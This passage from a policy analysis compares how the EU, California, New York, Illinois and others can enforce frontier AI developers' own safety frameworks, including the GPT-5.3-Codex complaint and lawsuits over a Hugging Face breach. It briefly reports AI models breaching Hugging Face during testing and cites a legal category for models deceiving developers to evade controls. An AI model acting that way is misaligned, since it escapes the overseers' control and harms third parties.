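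Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking "the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The AI Act still binds Meta, so it has to show by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risk.

### What the Commission can do about a release

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the enforcement powers as a sequence. The AI Office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then require the developer to comply, add safeguards or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever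 is higher.

If a signatory released a model that its own tiers ruled out, the Commission could have the model taken off the European market. It could fine the company only for breaching the AI Act, such as by failing to reduce a systemic risk, and not just for departing from a voluntary code. The company's own framework would be strong evidence, because the company would have written in it that the risk was unacceptable.

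The Commission has no duty to approve a model before release, so it would act only afterwards unless officials spot a problem in the company's report and act quickly. By then it would be too late to recall a model released with open weights.

Enforcement is also likely to start gently. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". An official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue". The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained that the first autonomous intrusion on record had happened just before the Commission gained its power to fine, and that Europe had responded with silence.

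If a developer offers during dialogue with the Commission to address a systemic risk in a particular way, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. A promise to hold a model back until its filters pass a certain test could become binding in this way.

The office may be too small to do much more, since a company with thousands of engineers can produce evidence faster than the office's AI safety unit can check it. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted 100 people in that unit alone. Christoph describes the unit as small and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

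### California's duty to obey one's own framework

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

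The words "comply with" turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the law doesn't require a developer to promise that it will ever withhold a model. The developer has to describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. Anthropic's current policy, which has no fixed release rule, could satisfy the law as well as Amazon's, which has one.

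If a company has such a rule and breaks it, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. SB 53 has no explicit provision for an order to stop the release or withdraw the model. It leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the state might seek an injunction under its general law against unfair business practices, but that would take longer and be less certain to succeed.

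California's $1 million fine is tiny for the companies it covers. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about 18 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $900 million, roughly 11 days' revenue. California's fine could grow if a court counted each day or each model version as a separate violation, but the law is unclear on this.

The Attorney General would also have to learn of a violation. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, summarizing its risk assessments and their results. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years, so investigators could obtain it later. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it also sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

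Neither these duties nor the incident-reporting rules require a company to tell the state that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as death or injury after a theft of model weights. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Even the Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly fit the list, since nobody died and it began in an evaluation.

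Employees may be the state's best source of information about violations. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing staff responsible for managing safety risks if they tell the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the law. If a chief executive rejected a safety panel's advice, a panel member could use this protection to report it. But rejecting the advice may not be a violation if the developer's framework gives the chief executive the final decision, as OpenAI's does.

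SB 53 is stricter than the companies' own rules in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already available in similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't argue that its model's weapons advice adds nothing because a rival's chatbot already gives similar advice. This closes the marginal-risk loophole, at least for information.

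### The ban New York dropped

New York came close to directly prohibiting unsafe deployment. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally made it illegal for a large developer to deploy a frontier model that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as weapons of mass destruction.

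The ban did not depend on the developer's framework. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, summarised it as covering a model that "the developer determines" would create such a risk. On that reading, the ban would have been a legal version of the Seoul condition, with the company's own assessment as the test. Cooley quotes stricter wording, under which a court could find the risk unreasonable even if the company had concluded otherwise.

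Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The final law, in force from 1 January 2027, mostly follows California's and requires developers to publish a framework and a transparency report.

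A reasonable objection to the ban was that a developer releasing a new kind of model would have had to guess how a judge might later rate a catastrophe that had not occurred. "Unreasonable risk" is a familiar idea in law, but courts usually apply it to accidents that have happened, with some record of similar ones. A clearer standard could have met this objection without removing the ban, but nobody had one ready that was both clear and widely accepted.

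Under the final text, New York can seek a penalty but has no specific power to block a dangerous model. However, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid a fee and has a current disclosure statement listing its owners and contacts. The state's financial regulator will run a new office that can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, and could perhaps use them to make companies report when a model crosses a threshold.

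### Illinois's audits

In July 2026, Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, passed the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, after the Senate had passed its version 52 to 5. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance.

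The duties resemble California's, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. Latham & Watkins reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028.

The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its stated protocols, not whether a model is safe. Akerman compares this to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge the investment. If a company released a model against its own rules, the auditor should find the breach, the company would have to publish the audit results as the law requires, and the Attorney General could then sue. By then, the model might have been in use for most of a year.

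An audit makes a company more likely to be caught, but that matters less when the fine is small. If the state would learn of one breach in ten without audits and seven in ten with them, the expected penalty for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $700,000. A company that stands to gain $50 million from an early launch would ignore either figure. Publicity is a stronger deterrent, since customers, investors and other regulators would read that an auditor had caught the company breaking its own safety rules.

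| Law | What the developer must do | What the state can do if the developer releases a model its framework says to withhold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | Demand documents, test the model, require safeguards, restrict or recall the model, impose a fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Sue for a penalty | $1 million per violation |
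| New York RAISE Act, original text | Not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Seek a penalty, whatever the framework says | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | Publish a framework and file a disclosure statement | Seek a penalty | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit | Sue for a penalty, with the audit as evidence | $1 million, then $3 million |

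Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice includes every major developer. It also cites a projection that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An Attorney General's office will struggle to follow that many releases as closely as it can follow a few.

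### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the law's first public test, and it came within six weeks of the law taking effect. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cyber capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, and the group argued that OpenAI had released the model without them.

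OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this ability. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

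The complaint has a fair basis in the text. OpenAI's framework explicitly links its biology rule to long, undirected tasks, but not its stricter cyber rule, which applies before any large-scale internal use. A reader would naturally conclude that the difference was deliberate. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the public learned of the narrower reading when the model that depended on it came out.

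SB 53's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, not the duty to comply with the framework. If the case went to court, OpenAI could therefore not win just by showing that it had sincerely misread its own document. A judge would have to decide what the document required. The outcome is hard to predict, because courts in contract disputes often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but courts can also be reluctant to impose a penalty when a rule is unclear.

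OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, writing in its system card that it did not have definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. It could have argued that no legal duty arose until a model had actually crossed the High threshold. That would be a bad rule, because the duty would almost never apply to models that companies merely "cannot rule out". But if treating a model as High makes every High safeguard legally binding, a cautious company takes on more liability than one that waits for proof.

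The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI has so far faced no publicly known consequences for its reading. In July, the Midas Project made a second allegation, against SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports the Midas Project's argument that SpaceXAI may have broken Californian law by failing to publish transparency information for its new model. This case would be easier to prove, because it depends on whether the company published the information.

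### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, which brought much heavier legal pressure. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was also likely to escalate.

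California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in a poorly supervised environment that was "flawed and exploitable". The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state argues in the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. These are allegations, and OpenAI has called the breach a warning and pointed to the safeguards it has added since.

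Claims like these don't depend on whether a company kept its own promises, so a developer with no framework, or a very vague one, could still have created a public nuisance. The alleged harm also happened during testing, before any release, so a rule about public deployment would not have prevented it.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over the launch of ChatGPT. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, later sought a temporary injunction to stop the company's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If granted, the injunction would pause development under general law, without relying on a capability threshold.

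### Direct action by the US government

The federal government has no statute like those of the three states. In June 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to frontier models before release. The order did not define which models it covers and, according to Crowell & Moring, left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Because the government has not published its testing framework, outsiders cannot tell what result would worry officials or whether two companies were treated the same, though a developer may learn how its own model did.

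Under a voluntary regime, the state has no power over a company that releases a model against its own rules. But in the same year, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, a far stronger intervention than anything SB 53 provides for.

An order can take effect within hours, and officials don't first have to prove that a company has broken its framework. This may suit an emergency, particularly if the government has intelligence that the developer lacks. But a developer cannot prepare safeguards for a threshold it has never seen. Secret criteria also make it hard to check that officials are acting on safety grounds and not favouring one company.

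The White House accord that six companies signed in September relies on the companies' own controls. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes a description of the accord as a "joint commitment" and "statement of principles". A company that released a model in breach of its framework would embarrass itself and the President, and might lose some goodwill, but the accord does not provide for fines or a power to recall the model.

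The federal government could also weaken the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety, and the White House has urged Congress to override such laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes as essentially a move to bring regulation to the federal level. A single federal law could be better than three state ones if it kept the duty to comply and raised the penalties. If it replaced the state laws with voluntary standards, companies would again be free to break their own rules.

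### China and South Korea

China controls releases without relying on company frameworks. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launching to the public. Regulators can therefore hold a product back, which no American state can do under its frontier AI law. But the assessments have concentrated on content and data, so a model with dangerous biological capabilities could pass them. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, so the state had no company rule to enforce.

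South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor safety incidents. It does not forbid release above a stated level of risk, so Naver's own rule against releasing an unsafe model is more demanding than the law. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period before imposing any.

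### Whether the laws reward vague frameworks

A legal duty to follow one's own framework makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to replace precise rules with vague ones. For example, a company might promise not to release a model if more than 5 percent of attacks on its safeguards succeed. If it found a rate of 6 percent and released the model anyway, it would break California law. Another company might promise only "appropriate" safeguards, find a rate of 30 percent, and also release its model. It could argue that it had not broken the law, even though attacks succeeded five times as often.

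Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, similarly argued that SB 53 requires little. In his summary, a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary rather than violate it. The option to change the plan matters most. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. The developer could therefore loosen a rule, release the model the next day, and publish its justification later in the 30-day period.

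It is harder to show that companies have weakened their commitments because of the law. Google loosened its wording in September 2025, the month California enacted SB 53, and xAI had done so in August. The timing is consistent with a response to the law, but neither company gave that as its reason. Anthropic dropped its fixed rule less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it complained of too little effective regulation, which is nearly the opposite of fearing a lawsuit. Many frameworks were also vague under the Seoul commitments, when breaking a promise carried no penalty. Companies like to keep their options open, and the science gives them a respectable reason to do so. The law has probably strengthened a habit they already had.

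A company might also limit its legal exposure by keeping its demanding promises in a document that no regulator can enforce. OpenAI keeps its main release rules in its Preparedness Framework, separate from the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for legal compliance. If only the second document counts as its framework under SB 53, breaking a rule that appears only in the first may not be a violation. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the split, such as fitting two legal systems' terminology into one text, and a court might well treat both documents as part of its framework.

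SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, so the state can test the claims a company must make to gain a reputation for strict rules. For example, OpenAI wrote in a recent policy statement that it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". That statement would make it awkward for OpenAI to tell a judge that the framework is only guidance.

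The small fines also help, because a $1 million penalty gives companies little reason to rewrite their frameworks in vaguer terms, especially if enterprise customers want firm commitments. Lawsuits and bad publicity cost more, but vague wording offers limited protection from those, as OpenAI is finding in California. If legislators raised the penalty to European levels and still let companies choose their own wording, companies would have a much stronger incentive to write vaguely.

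The European code deals with vagueness more directly because it regulates the content of the framework. A signatory needs measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification, and the AI Office can object that these are inadequate before any breach occurs, so vagueness is itself a fault. The code is weaker on safeguards. It requires only a "high-level description" of the measures a company would need at each tier, so a company could again promise only "appropriate" measures.

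A state could close much of this gap by requiring every framework to name the test its safeguards must pass and the passing score, while letting the company choose the score. Some companies would set it low, perhaps as low as in Meta's illustration, where safeguards hold against 40 percent of typical attacks. But customers, rivals and legislators could object to a published score, and an auditor in Illinois could quickly check whether the safeguards met it.
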